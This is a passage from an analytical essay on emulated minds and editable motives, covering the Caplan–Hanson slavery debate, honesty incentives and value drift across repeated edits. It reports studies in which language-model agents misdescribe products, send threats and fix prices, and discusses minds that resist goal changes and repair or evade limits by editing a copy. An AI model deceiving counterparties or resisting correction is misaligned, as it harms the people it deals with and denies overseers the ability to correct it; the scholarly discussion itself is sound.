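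Governments could forbid the worst edits, but they also compete with each other. Shulman notes that if economies double in weeks, a country that allows self-sacrificing emulations could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their restrictions to keep up. Bostrom adds that they may do so before they fall behind, because they can see it coming. This is his main reason for thinking that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process.

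In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued about how far law could change these outcomes. Hughes said that societies can choose which traits selection rewards. Hanson answered that he had analysed a world with little regulation because it was the simplest place to start, not because he recommended it. He also argued that the further rules push wages above their unregulated level, the more people gain by evading the rules. The same presumably applies to edits, so a ban on an edit that adds 5 per cent to output would be easier to enforce than a ban on one that doubles it.

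Hanson nevertheless expects emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust one another more than people do today. One reason is that he thinks most would be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more, and he expects older minds to be calmer and more honest. He also expects emulations to be agreeable and conscientious, because such people are more productive. In the blog post *Forage vs Farm Future*, he suggests that emulations might do well with the habits that farming societies taught, such as self-sacrifice and self-control. He also suggests that poverty would make it easier to enforce such norms through fear.

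These predictions rest mostly on averages among living people, which are a weak guide to what happens once owners can edit motives. Even if agreeable workers are more productive on average, an owner may prefer an agreeable worker who lacks a particular scruple. Hanson's predictions are also mixed. He expects emulations to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, as people who get and keep power do now. He also expects them to favour their own lineages so strongly that firms and cities would need strict rules against nepotism, and that kind of loyalty gives outsiders little protection.

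The better argument for honesty is that dishonest emulations would be easier to catch and punish. A court could use an archived copy of the negotiator to learn what it knew when it quoted the rival's price. Police could send a temporary copy to read through private files and report only violations of the law. Alexander is sceptical of this kind of argument because he thinks Hanson too readily assumes that competition will lead people to the best institutions. He calls this a dangerous assumption for anyone predicting the future.

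Reputation depends less on good government. Customers who have dealt with one copy know roughly what to expect from the rest, which Hanson sees as an advantage for large families of copies. But the copies would also share the blame. If a million copies each bluff once a day and one bluff in 100,000 comes to light, the family has ten scandals a day. A human firm can dismiss a liar and insist that its other staff are honest, but that claim is hard to believe when all the staff are copies from the same saved state. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse to deal with any copy in a family if one of them has deliberately defaulted.

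### What happens when AI agents compete

Two experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are relevant to parts of this argument. The models aren't copies of anyone's brain, so the comparison with emulations is loose.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches for electronic goods. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. In one version, which also used the customers' comments, a trained model beat its untrained version about 56 per cent of the time, and the share of its pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. One pitch written after training described a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't mention the material.

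The researchers ran similar contests for votes and for attention on social media, and told the models to be truthful. Misconduct still increased in nine of ten comparisons. But it isn't clear that lying won customers over. In the other model, one kind of training raised misdescriptions from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of pitches but barely changed sales. The simulated customers also never received the goods, so they couldn't discover a lie and shop elsewhere.

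The results were different when agents dealt with each other repeatedly. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied AI agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email one another. An AI judge, combined with checks against the simulation's records, flagged 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails for false claims, manipulation, threats or price-fixing. Models that made more money when running a business alone were no more likely to send such emails, and such emails became less common over the year.

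This is some evidence against the idea that productive agents must be ruthless, but it covers only 13 models, and nobody made extra copies of the profitable ones. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The agent's reasoning was available for 218 of the flagged emails, and it confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of them.

Li and colleagues also found that the odds of a bad email were 1.65 times as high when the other party had recently sent one. If emulations also responded in kind, an edited negotiator would soon hear more lies from its suppliers. This would reduce its profits from bluffing, but it would also make honest negotiators less honest.

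### When honesty would pay

The growth example shows roughly how often a dishonest lineage could be caught and still outgrow its rivals. Suppose the edit still adds 5 per cent to output every round, and each exposure cuts the lineage's output by 30 per cent in the round when it happens. The edited lineage gains on its rivals if it is exposed once every eight rounds (1.05⁸ × 0.7 = 1.03), but loses ground if it is exposed once every seven (1.05⁷ × 0.7 = 0.985).

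Anonymous dealings would favour the bluffer, because the next supplier wouldn't know about the last bluff. A firm might launch an unknown lineage for each swindle and abandon it afterwards. This would be difficult in Hanson's scenario, because he expects about a thousand well-known lineages to earn most of the wages and to discriminate against less common ones. But Hanson also suggested in 1994 that emulations might have more conscious control over their faces, which could make a stranger's lies harder to detect.

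Technology could also make bluffing pointless. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer where two parties each place a copy of themselves and which outputs only a yes or no. A supplier's copy could enter the safe with the negotiator's copy, look at the rival quotation, report whether it was genuine, and then be deleted along with everything it had seen. If suppliers routinely asked for this, the firm would gain nothing from a negotiator who could invent quotations.

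Where courts are weak, the rewards for ruthlessness could be far larger than 5 per cent. Hanson warned that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. Bostrom worries about theft on a larger scale, through an open coup or through quietly influencing governments to pass unfair laws. An honest lineage could lose everything this way even if it were more productive than its rivals.

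Edits that nobody can detect are dangerous because they lead people to distrust everyone, as when suppliers marked down every negotiator by 6 per cent. The auditors Bostrom imagines could help. If they could inspect a mind and certify that it had a scruple about lying, customers might pay extra for it, which they would have no reason to do for a merely prudent negotiator. But the knowledge that let an auditor recognise a scruple in a simulated brain would also help a firm remove one neatly.

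Reputation also protects only people who can respond to mistreatment. A supplier that discovers a lie can take its business elsewhere. But someone injured by a faulty product may never find out who hid the defect, and a copy due for deletion in an hour can't withhold future business. Competition could therefore produce a negotiator who never lies to a regular supplier but has no objection to harming people who can't retaliate against the firm.

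## Would owners want docile emulations?

The firm would worry about its negotiator as well as its suppliers, because the negotiator might refuse an order, pass confidential prices to a rival or try to leave. In the summer of 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that owners would avoid such trouble by copying docile people and treating the copies as slaves. His colleague Hanson thought docile slaves would be poor workers, and the two argued about it on their blogs for several weeks.

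### Caplan's case

In his review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, an economics website, Caplan starts from Hanson's prediction that owners would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan asks why owners wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve an employer without complaint.

In July Caplan argued his case in five steps. First, most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Second, humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, which could include slavery. Third, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what they can do, especially if the owner can choose docile ones. Fourth, copying lets an owner remove that ignorance by giving a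 few dozen copies "life-or-death incentives" and holding all the others to the standard they reach. Fifth, the owners would stay in control, since treating emulations well would cost more as their numbers grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Replying to Hanson on Econlib in June, Caplan pointed out that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. Owners who didn't know what each slave could produce therefore added rewards to their punishments. Caplan thinks the owners of emulations would know what each one could produce, and could rely much more on terror.

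But in another Econlib post, Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them. American slaveholders sent rebellious people to "breakers" for this reason, and Caplan sees emulation as a quicker way to get the same result.

Caplan offers little evidence for the first step. He expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat animals, more like characters in a video game. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people lose sympathy for someone who turns out to be a machine. Commenters answered with stories in which people feel sorry for robots. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he thinks his scenario would be a great outcome for everybody who matters.

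Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that scanning destroys the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This makes mass slavery less likely at the start, but a promise to the first volunteers might not bind later owners of their copies. One of Caplan's commenters suggested that some people might also volunteer because they like to serve. Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery could change, and that copies of a single enslaved emulation could then fill a whole slave sector.

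### Do obedient people work well?

Hanson's main objection is that docility could make workers less productive. He writes in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter more than a worker's other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Today's most productive workers aren't well described as docile, and docility doesn't suit jobs that require creativity, initiative or persuasion. Hanson concludes that slaves would be at a disadvantage either way, because owners would have to put up with rebellions or with workers too docile to do the job well.

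Hanson makes a similar argument about pain, which he thinks motivates people only in the most routine and physical jobs. Caplan replied that most research on motivation covers people who are free to quit and would leave an employer who hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. Hanson answered that Soviet slave labour was normally unproductive, and Caplan responded that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to produce as much as possible. The bomb is only one case, and the scientists presumably had other reasons to work hard, such as patriotism, whose effects nobody can separate from those of fear.

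A commenter under Caplan's post had employed a man on work release from prison. The man couldn't risk disagreeing with him, because any complaint could send him back to jail, and he got less done than he did later as a free employee. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how obedience could make a worker less useful to an owner. An emulated negotiator that is afraid to contradict its manager won't mention that the manager's plan will fail.

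Caplan and Hanson were partly arguing about different quantities. Caplan thinks modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do, because a worker who can threaten to quit keeps more of what they produce. That could be true even if slaves produced less. But in Hanson's scenario most emulations earn little more than a subsistence wage, so an owner would gain little by taking the excess. Caplan's point applies much more strongly to a well-paid human programmer.

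### What slaveholders paid for

Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, and Hanson summarised what he found in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Owning someone can mean controlling their pain, their actions and their income. Owners usually took full control of all three when the work was simple, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. In complex jobs they often left the details to the slave, seldom inflicted pain, and let the slave keep some of the income. Other owners treated a slave rather like a debtor, letting the slave choose a job and a home but requiring regular payments. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, where full control is inefficient, and thinks an ordinary loan would give a lender most of what slavery could give an owner.

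Other research supports the distinction between simple and complex work. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea proposed a model in which close supervision and pain suit work that mainly takes effort, while ordinary rewards suit work that takes care. In *Slavery and Information* (2013), Dari-Mattiacci found that slaves in Rome and the Atlantic world were more likely to gain their freedom if they did work that owners found hard to judge. The prospect of freedom gave them a reason to do that work well when nobody was watching.

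Hanson also looked at slave prices in the American South, where buyers paid more for men, light skin, a craftsman's skills, and a guarantee that the person wasn't sick or likely to run away. He found no data on docility, but surely a guarantee against escape is close to a guarantee of docility. A survey of American slavery by Jenny Bourne of Carleton College lists temperament among the things that affected prices. Skilled workers sold for 40 to 55 per cent more, while people whom owners considered troublesome, including runaways and thieves, sold for less. In Louisiana a buyer could cancel the purchase of someone who turned out to run away often. So Hanson seems to have underestimated how much buyers cared about obedience. They may still have cared more about skill, but Bourne doesn't say how large the discount on troublesome slaves was.

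The historian Bradley Hansen thought Hanson's review of the literature was "a bit too quick". In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), he corrects Hanson's claim that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. Slaves were 57 per cent of the population in South Carolina and at least 25 per cent in Tennessee, and Bourne's figure for the whole South in 1860 is 32 per cent. Hanson also wrote that white men fathered only 1 or 2 per cent of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the figure, and that as many as 10 per cent of former slaves told some interviewers their father was white. He added that he knew of no historian who treated slavery and indentured servitude as equivalent, and that Southerners had well-developed credit markets and used them to buy slaves.

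Two of these corrections weaken Hanson's argument about emulations. He treats the rarity of slavery as a sign that it is seldom efficient, but slavery isn't rare when it includes a third of a region's population. He also expects debt to serve most of the purposes of slavery, yet Southern slaveholders had plenty of credit and kept their slaves. Hanson has another explanation for this: full control was especially productive on plantations. If that is right, the South is a poor guide to what an owner would do with a skilled negotiator.

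Bourne's survey shows that slaveholders didn't pay the whole cost of controlling slaves. Southern states organised patrols of citizens to keep order and catch runaways. Owners of emulations would have more reason to want docile ones if they had to pay the whole cost of control than if they could call on the police.

Some owners may want obedience even when it isn't profitable. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson describes reading a collection of advice that slaveholders wrote for each other in the mid-1800s. Most of the threats seemed to enforce rules about such things as when to get up, whom to marry, which church to attend and how to wash. Hanson had previously assumed that slaveholders used pain mainly to make people work harder. He suspects they were displaying their dominance while telling themselves that they were helping.

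He argues that if such rules are inefficient, competition should remove them. Competition would put pressure on the firm with the negotiator, but perhaps not on a rich human who keeps emulated servants and doesn't need to make a profit from them.

### Docile people and robot-like ones

Hanson also consulted personality research, which usually describes people by five broad traits. Docility is grouped with being submissive, dependent and pliant under "passivity". Of the five traits, passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset, but also with agreeableness and low openness to new ideas. According to Hanson, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs, since neurotic people tend to be less productive and the effect of openness depends on the job.

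These correlations are averages among living people, and an owner of emulations doesn't have to copy an average person. Even if docile people are usually anxious, a few will be calm, and one calm, docile donor could supply a million workers. The correlations are more informative about editing. If people are docile partly because they are anxious, an edit that makes the negotiator more docile by making it more anxious would damage its work, and an edit that calms it might make it less obedient.

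Caplan expects emulated workers to be "robot-like", which to him means more than docile. Hanson challenged him to test his criticisms on five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan published the results on his blog Bet On It as *Hanson's Predictions*. He expects emulations to identify with their owners' interests, to have little personality in the human sense, and hardly ever to disagree or organise themselves. Doing a bad job for their creators would upset them most. He judged the five pages 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same notes, and attributed half of that to Caplan's taking "robot-like" so literally.

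Workers can be obedient and still have a personality. Soldiers, for example, obey orders but still have friends, tell jokes and form opinions about their officers. Caplan's argument gives owners a reason to choose workers who don't rebel, but much less reason to want workers without a personality, especially for jobs that involve talking to customers.

### Supervising someone a thousand times faster

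Caplan's fourth step assumes that owners can tell how well their workers are doing. In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey objected that this is plausible only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay uniform for a long time. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through nearly three years between a human owner's daily checks. McCluskey compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a setting in which slavery did not work well. The top managers might do thousands of years of work between checks. He expected companies that waited for their human owners' decisions to lose to companies whose managers could use their own judgment.

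An owner could use emulated supervisors, who would be fast enough. But McCluskey expected emulated managers to sympathise with their emulated workers, as human managers do with theirs. If so, it might not matter much that humans had so little sympathy, because humans wouldn't be giving the daily orders. An owner who wanted harsh treatment would have to find supervisors willing to provide it and a way to check on them.

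A firm can learn what its negotiator usually achieves by running a hundred copies through the same practice deal. But copies from one saved state differ mainly in what happens to them. A copy that gets a bad price from a real supplier has probably met a tougher supplier, so the firm would be punishing it for bad luck. Caplan expects good information to prevent this kind of waste. If the firm lowered its quota, it would punish fewer unlucky copies, but it would also leave the lucky ones room to slack.

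### When docility pays

Suppose each copy of an emulation produces output worth 100, its hardware costs 95, and its supervision costs 3. The owner keeps 2. An edit makes the emulation more docile and cuts supervision costs to 1, but it reduces output slightly in a routine job and more in a creative one.

| | Output | Hardware | Supervision | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 100 | 95 | 3 | 2 |
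| Docile, routine job | 99.5 | 95 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Docile, creative job | 97 | 95 | 1 | 1 |

The owner would make the edit only in the routine job. In general, the edit is profitable when it saves more on supervision than it loses in output. Supervision costs only 3 before the edit, so any edit that reduces output by more than 3 would leave the owner worse off.

Hanson's condition that rebellions must be frequent and costly fits this example. If supervising the unedited emulation in the creative job cost 5 instead of 3, it would leave no surplus, and the docile version's surplus of 1 would look attractive. But the owner could also hire a free emulation. Suppose it needs supervision costing only 1, because it wants to keep its job, and demands 1 more than the cost of its hardware. It would then leave a surplus of 3, which is more than the docile slave leaves in the creative job and only slightly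 less than it leaves in the routine one.

With surpluses this thin, small costs determine whether owning an emulation is profitable. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* pointed out that if an emulation earns only 0.1 per cent more than it needs to subsist, monitoring that costs 0.1 per cent leaves the owner nothing. The commenter also suggested that an owner could get around this by raising one emulation in an extremely punishing environment and then copying it. Every copy would expect punishment, so the owner would seldom have to carry it out. Whether the first docile worker was made by this kind of training or by an edit, the cost per copy would be tiny if a million copies were made. The loss of output would not shrink in the same way, because each docile copy would produce less.

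Hanson also expects automation to keep making jobs more complex. Routine jobs are the easiest to automate with ordinary software, so emulations would be least likely to have the jobs where docility is most useful.

### Stimulants and the reward switch

Alexander thinks owners could go further than slavery. His argument in *Book Review* begins with the targeted stimulants described earlier, which would keep workers' minds from drifting. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an emulation that drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. Alexander expects its employer would just increase its dose rather than delete it.

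Alexander then turns to wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. This requires surgery in a living person, but would take a line of code in an emulation. If emulations controlled their own reward systems, they would not need leisure. If their employers controlled them, Alexander argues, workers might never think about anything except the task in front of them, and never want to. He considers this more abject than slavery. A slave who works to avoid a beating can still hate the work and plan to escape, but a worker whose pleasure the employer controls may come to want whatever the employer rewards.

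Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, using Alexander as an example. Alexander worked full-time as a psychiatrist and wrote long, careful essays in his spare time. Hanson doubts that Alexander would be much more productive on drugs that made him forget about sex and concentrate on his immediate tasks. He thinks many copies of Alexander, more or less as he is, would be in demand in an emulation economy. He adds that people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and pay attention to office politics. He offers no assurances about the long term, but can't see "thoughtless workers" being the most productive in the early period.

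The answer on stimulants is good, because a dose that kept the negotiator's mind on its price list might also keep it from wondering why the supplier was stalling. The remark about office politics is less convincing. Someone who gets promoted by being good at politics isn't necessarily worth more to the firm, and an owner might be glad to have a thousand workers who never competed for promotion.

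Hanson's reply also doesn't address the reward switch, which needn't produce thoughtless workers. If breaks and friendships raise output, an employer could reward those too. The more serious difficulty is that a person or program has to decide when to reward the worker. If a firm rewards its negotiator for every signed contract, the negotiator will sign a lot of contracts, many of them on bad terms. Like a slaveholder with a whip, an employer with a reward switch has to recognize good work when it happens, which is hard in the careful, complicated jobs where owners used to offer slaves their freedom instead.

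### Would an eager worker be better than an obedient one?

An owner might avoid this difficulty by editing the negotiator to enjoy negotiating well. The negotiator would then care about the result even when nobody was checking, so nobody would need to press a switch.

Such an edit would avoid Hanson's objection that slavery hurts motivation. Rihll (2021), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, argues that skilled slaves in Greece and Rome wanted to become more productive because they hoped to be freed, and that slavery was compatible with technical progress when owners relied on rewards. An owner who could create eagerness directly would get the effort without offering freedom, or even a bonus. Bourne suggests that the rewards American slaveholders offered may have helped to end slavery, because they gave enslaved people some experience of freedom. Owners who made emulations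 eager by editing them would face less of that risk.

In the numerical example, an eager negotiator that still produced 100 and needed supervision costing only 1 would leave its owner a surplus of 4, more than the free emulation leaves and far more than the docile one leaves in creative work. *Incentive Enhancing Preferences* by Bowles, Gintis and Osborne (2001) discusses traits of this general kind, which make workers respond better to an employer's incentives. It notes that such traits need not make the worker better off. Whether an edited worker's contentment could justify the edit is a separate question.

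Hanson's objection about initiative may still apply to an eager negotiator, depending on what it is eager to do. If it is eager to please its manager, it may agree with bad plans and hold back bad news, much as a frightened worker would. A negotiator eager to make good deals may instead argue with the manager or ignore an order that would spoil one. This second kind of eagerness is probably more profitable in creative work, but it is not docility, so an owner would sometimes have to choose between good work and unquestioning obedience.

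A crude edit might also produce the wrong sort of eagerness. An owner who boosted the negotiator's dopamine to make it more enthusiastic could turn it into a gambler, like some of the Parkinson's patients mentioned earlier. Copying somebody who already loved negotiating would be safer and cheaper.

### Loyal to the owner and ruthless to everyone else

An emulated negotiator's dislike of deceiving people may lose the firm a discount, but it also keeps the negotiator from inflating its expenses or taking a bribe from the supplier. If the firm removed that dislike, it would have to check the negotiator's accounts as well as the contracts it negotiates.

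Suppose removing this scruple raises the negotiator's output from 100 to 101, but the firm must now spend 5 on supervision instead of 3. Its surplus falls from 2 to 1 (101 − 95 − 5). If the firm could also make the negotiator so loyal that supervision cost only 1, the surplus would be 5. Owners would therefore be very tempted by a worker who obeys them but is unscrupulous towards outsiders, as long as the outsiders couldn't make the owners pay for what the worker did.

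People can certainly, to some extent, be both faithful to a superior and hard on subordinates. Caplan, writing on Econlib, thinks slaveholders treated domestic servants better than field hands partly because people feel more sympathy for those they see every day. Overseers saw the field hands every day too, but Caplan says owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy. Overseers also had to serve the owner faithfully.

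The arrangement often went wrong. Hanson reports in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that owners could see a good harvest more easily than the gradual harm that overwork did to slaves, which tempted overseers to get a large crop now even if later years were worse. Most overseers had no direct stake in the farm's profits, and many changed jobs often. Harsh overseers were easier to find than harsh overseers who put the owner's long-term interests first. Some owners gave overseers complete discretion and refused to hear complaints, and a few overseers used that freedom to beat and rape people.

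Finding such a person to copy might still be easier than making one with an edit. The drugs and injuries described earlier don't affect feelings about suppliers and feelings about employers separately. An edit that damped the negotiator's guilt about deceiving a supplier would probably also damp its guilt about deceiving the firm. To avoid that, technicians would have to weaken one scruple while preserving or strengthening another that may depend on many of the same cells.

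A merely docile negotiator, which kept its scruples but bluffed on orders, wouldn't start stealing. But it wouldn't spot chances to cheat on its own either, and the firm would have to explicitly order each lie. Those orders would make the firm easier to investigate, so a dishonest owner might well prefer a negotiator that would lie without being told to.

Even if the combination were perfect, it would matter whom the negotiator was loyal to. If it obeyed its current manager, a crooked manager could use it to rob the shareholders, and it would have no scruples to make it refuse. If it was loyal to the firm that first edited it, any other firm that bought a copy would be buying a spy. If its loyalty passed to the buyer, the copy would know the seller's secrets and no longer be loyal to the seller.

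Outsiders would also have reason to object to ruthless emulations. In the American South, powerful outsiders got laws passed to protect themselves. Bourne notes that owners faced fines and sometimes damages if their slaves stole from or injured others. Owners typically could not order slaves to collect debts or beat white men. An owner who had to pay for the harm an emulation did would lose much of the profit from making it ruthless, but only if the victims could find out who was responsible.

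Owners who didn't want to edit anyone might still be unable to rely on a slave's conscience. To prevent theft, many slaveholders limited what their slaves could grow and sell, often to corn or brown cotton. Those slaves may have been scrupulous towards one another but seen nothing wrong in taking from a man who took everything they produced. An enslaved emulation working as a negotiator might reason the same way about the firm's bank account, even after an edit that made it more honest in general.

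## Would values stay stable once editing was routine?

So far the firm has edited its negotiator once or twice. An emulation that worked for subjective decades might go through hundreds of edits, each meant to make it calmer, quicker or better at its job, and its values could shift as a result. Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind or lineage wants, whether or not its earlier versions would have approved. Several writers on AI have argued that an intelligent mind would try hard to prevent it. Their argument is good, but it assumes a mind that chooses its own edits, understands them and knows what it wants.

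### Why a mind would refuse to change its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) discusses a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk*. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, all its future play will improve, but if the change also subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly by its present standards from then on. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail and clarify their goals before they change anything. In his example, an agent that loves books would not want a malicious arsonist to give it the goal of burning them.

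In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. This AI wouldn't remove its own desire for paperclips, because there would then be fewer paperclips. So the argument works equally well for good and pointless goals.

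In symbols, a mind should accept an edit only if:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{now}} \mid \text{edit}] > \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{now}} \mid \text{no edit}]$$

Here *U*<sub>now</sub> scores outcomes by the mind's present values, and 𝔼 is the score it expects on average. The edit changes what the mind will do later, but the mind judges the results by what it cares about today. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that a highly intelligent system would change its goals to something easier to achieve. That would make sense for a system that scored the future by its new goals. A negotiator that reasoned this way could hate lying and still welcome an edit that would make it content to lie.

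Stability also depends on exactly what the mind cares about. Omohundro imagines that the chess robot keeps a count of its wins. A robot that wants to win games gains nothing by tampering with the count, but one that wants a high count can raise it directly. Similarly, the negotiator may want suppliers to know the truth, in which case an edit that removed its guilt would threaten what it cares about. But if it mainly wants to avoid feeling guilty, the same edit would give it what it wants.

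In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) limits the argument to final goals, the things a mind wants for their own sake. A mind should be willing to change its other goals when it learns something new. If a supplier went bankrupt, the negotiator could stop courting it without any change in the negotiator's values. Bostrom suggests that preserving final goals could matter more to software than preserving any particular copy, since a program can duplicate itself exactly.

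Sometimes, though, a mind would serve its present values best by changing them. If suppliers won't deal with a negotiator because they don't trust it, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check the change. Omohundro credits Shulman with a nastier case, where a mind gives itself a desire for revenge whatever the consequences, to deter attackers. Goals also take up storage, so a mind might delete a part of them it never expects to use. Omohundro considers this unlikely, but an owner trying to save on hardware might, for the same reason, want to delete a scruple that hadn't come up in years.

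Copying creates another exception. Suppose Ann cares only about her own future selves, and makes two copies, Beth and Carol. If the copies are exact, each will care only about her own future selves, so Beth won't care about Carol. But Ann cares equally about both. Shulman points out that Ann would want to edit them to care about each other.

### Gandhi takes a weaker pill

Gandhi's decision is easy because the pill would transform him all at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. With 99 per cent of his reluctance left, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

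Suppose that Gandhi, after careful thought, would take pills until he had 95 per cent of his reluctance to kill, because below that he can't be sure of remaining a pacifist. The decision about the sixth pill then falls to a man with 95 per cent of his reluctance, who cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90. The man at 90 would be comfortable at 85. After twenty rounds of five pills, Gandhi has raised $100 million and has no reluctance left, although none of the men along the way thought he was making a serious mistake.

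A Gandhi who foresaw all this could refuse the first pill, and the goal-preservation argument would then still hold. Alexander finds this odd, because Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that might never affect his behaviour. Alexander suggests fixing a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The oath may well not be enough, because at 95 per cent he will want to move the limit to 90. The negotiator could make a similar arrangement only with somebody its owner couldn't edit, bribe or switch off.

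A limit is easier to keep when it falls at an obvious stopping point. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seems harmless, and at ten past it seems harmless again. Midnight is a good limit because it is a round number and no later stopping point is as obvious. For an emulation, "no edits to my conscience" would be easier to keep than "no more than 5 per cent", which would be more like stopping at 12:10.

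Omohundro doubts that designers could solve the problem by building the limit into the mind. He expects that a system made to feel nauseous at the thought of changing its own code would find a way round the nausea if it saw an advantage in the change, perhaps by building a separate agent to do what it couldn't. A negotiator with a horror of editing itself could likewise edit a copy and let the copy take over its job.

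### A hundred edits

Gandhi's pills have an exact and known effect on his conscience, but nobody could measure an emulation's scruples to the nearest per cent, and an edit meant to improve its attention might weaken one unnoticed. Arbital distinguishes wanting to keep one's preferences from having the skill to do so. A mind that can't predict what its edits will do has to either take some risks or refuse all edits, and refusing would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom warns that an emulation's inherited values could easily become corrupted while technicians upload, run or enhance it.

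Even small losses add up. Suppose each edit independently preserves 99 per cent of whatever remains of the original commitments. The share left after *n* edits is:

$$x_n = 0.99^{\,n}$$

If each edit preserves 99 per cent of the commitments, half are gone after 69 edits and about 37 per cent remain after 100. At one edit per subjective week, 100 edits take a little under two subjective years. At a thousand times human speed, that is less than 17 hours, so a human owner could go home at four in the afternoon and return at nine the next morning to a negotiator that had lost most of its original commitments. If each edit preserved 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent would remain after 100 edits, but only about 37 per cent after 1,000.

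Salamon said in her talk that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". She was speaking in passing about emulations that try to make themselves cleverer, and didn't explain how this would happen. One possible explanation is that small losses of values compound over repeated edits, but this doesn't show how quickly values would actually be lost.

The example also treats edits as independent, which they may not be. If they all strain the same weak commitment, the negotiator might lose only that one, but if several commitments depend on one that fails, the loss could be much faster than 1 per cent an edit. The commitments aren't equally important either. A negotiator that loses its reluctance to accept edits will probably lose other commitments sooner. A firm that picks edits for profit will tend to remove the scruples that cost it money, so what remains after 100 edits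 wouldn't be a random 37 per cent.

Changes in values can also be welcome. A negotiator that stopped distrusting foreigners would have drifted from its original values, but most people would think it had improved. People change their values throughout their lives, and Bostrom notes that they often seem happy to, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. For example, somebody who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

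The most important omission is correction. Suppose that after each edit, technicians find and restore a share *r* of everything that is missing compared with the original. Then:

$$x_{n+1} = 0.99\,x_n + r\,(1 - 0.99\,x_n)$$

The share of original commitments settles at about 92 per cent if *r* is 0.1 and about 50 per cent if *r* is 0.01, however many edits follow. So even fairly poor repairs can stop the decline, as long as they continue.

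To notice the change, the technicians would need to compare each version with an early saved state. If they compared it only with the version before, they would see a difference of 1 per cent every time and might reasonably dismiss it as noise. They could also undo the edits with a reset, though as usual the mind would lose what it had learned since the save. The firm would have little reason to do either if it was glad the missing commitments were gone.

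### When somebody else chooses the pill

The Gandhi argument works only if Gandhi can refuse. If a firm can edit its negotiator without asking, the firm's goals determine which edits go ahead. The negotiator may have an excellent reason to reject an edit but no way to stop it.

People who force an edit on someone may mean well. On the forum LessWrong, erratio imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing any of his other values. A serial killer is hiding under Gandhi's bed, and erratio asks whether it would be ethical to force Gandhi to take the pill so that he has a chance to save his own life. A firm that would otherwise delete its negotiator for refusing to bluff could offer a similar excuse for editing it.

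Suppose Gandhi takes the pill and is then offered an antidote. He may see little reason to take it, since killing no longer seems wrong to him. Omohundro's agent, once it wants to burn books, would have even less interest in a cure, because it would burn fewer books if it loved them again. According to the goal-preservation argument, a mind has reason to protect whatever goals it currently has, so a mind that had reason to resist a bad edit will have reason to resist repair once the edit is made. Someone who wants to be able to undo an edit should therefore arrange for that beforehand, without relying on the edited mind's agreement.

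### One person, several motives

*Self-modification, morality, and drugs* points out that the Gandhi example describes a person whose considered conclusions agree with his moral impulses. It contrasts him with people who have untreated pollen allergies, who have to care about pollen because they can't think straight while sneezing, but would presumably be glad to stop caring. An emulated negotiator might see its scruple as a conviction or as something more like hay fever. If it has decided that bluffing is a harmless custom among traders but still can't bring itself to bluff, it might ask to have the scruple removed.

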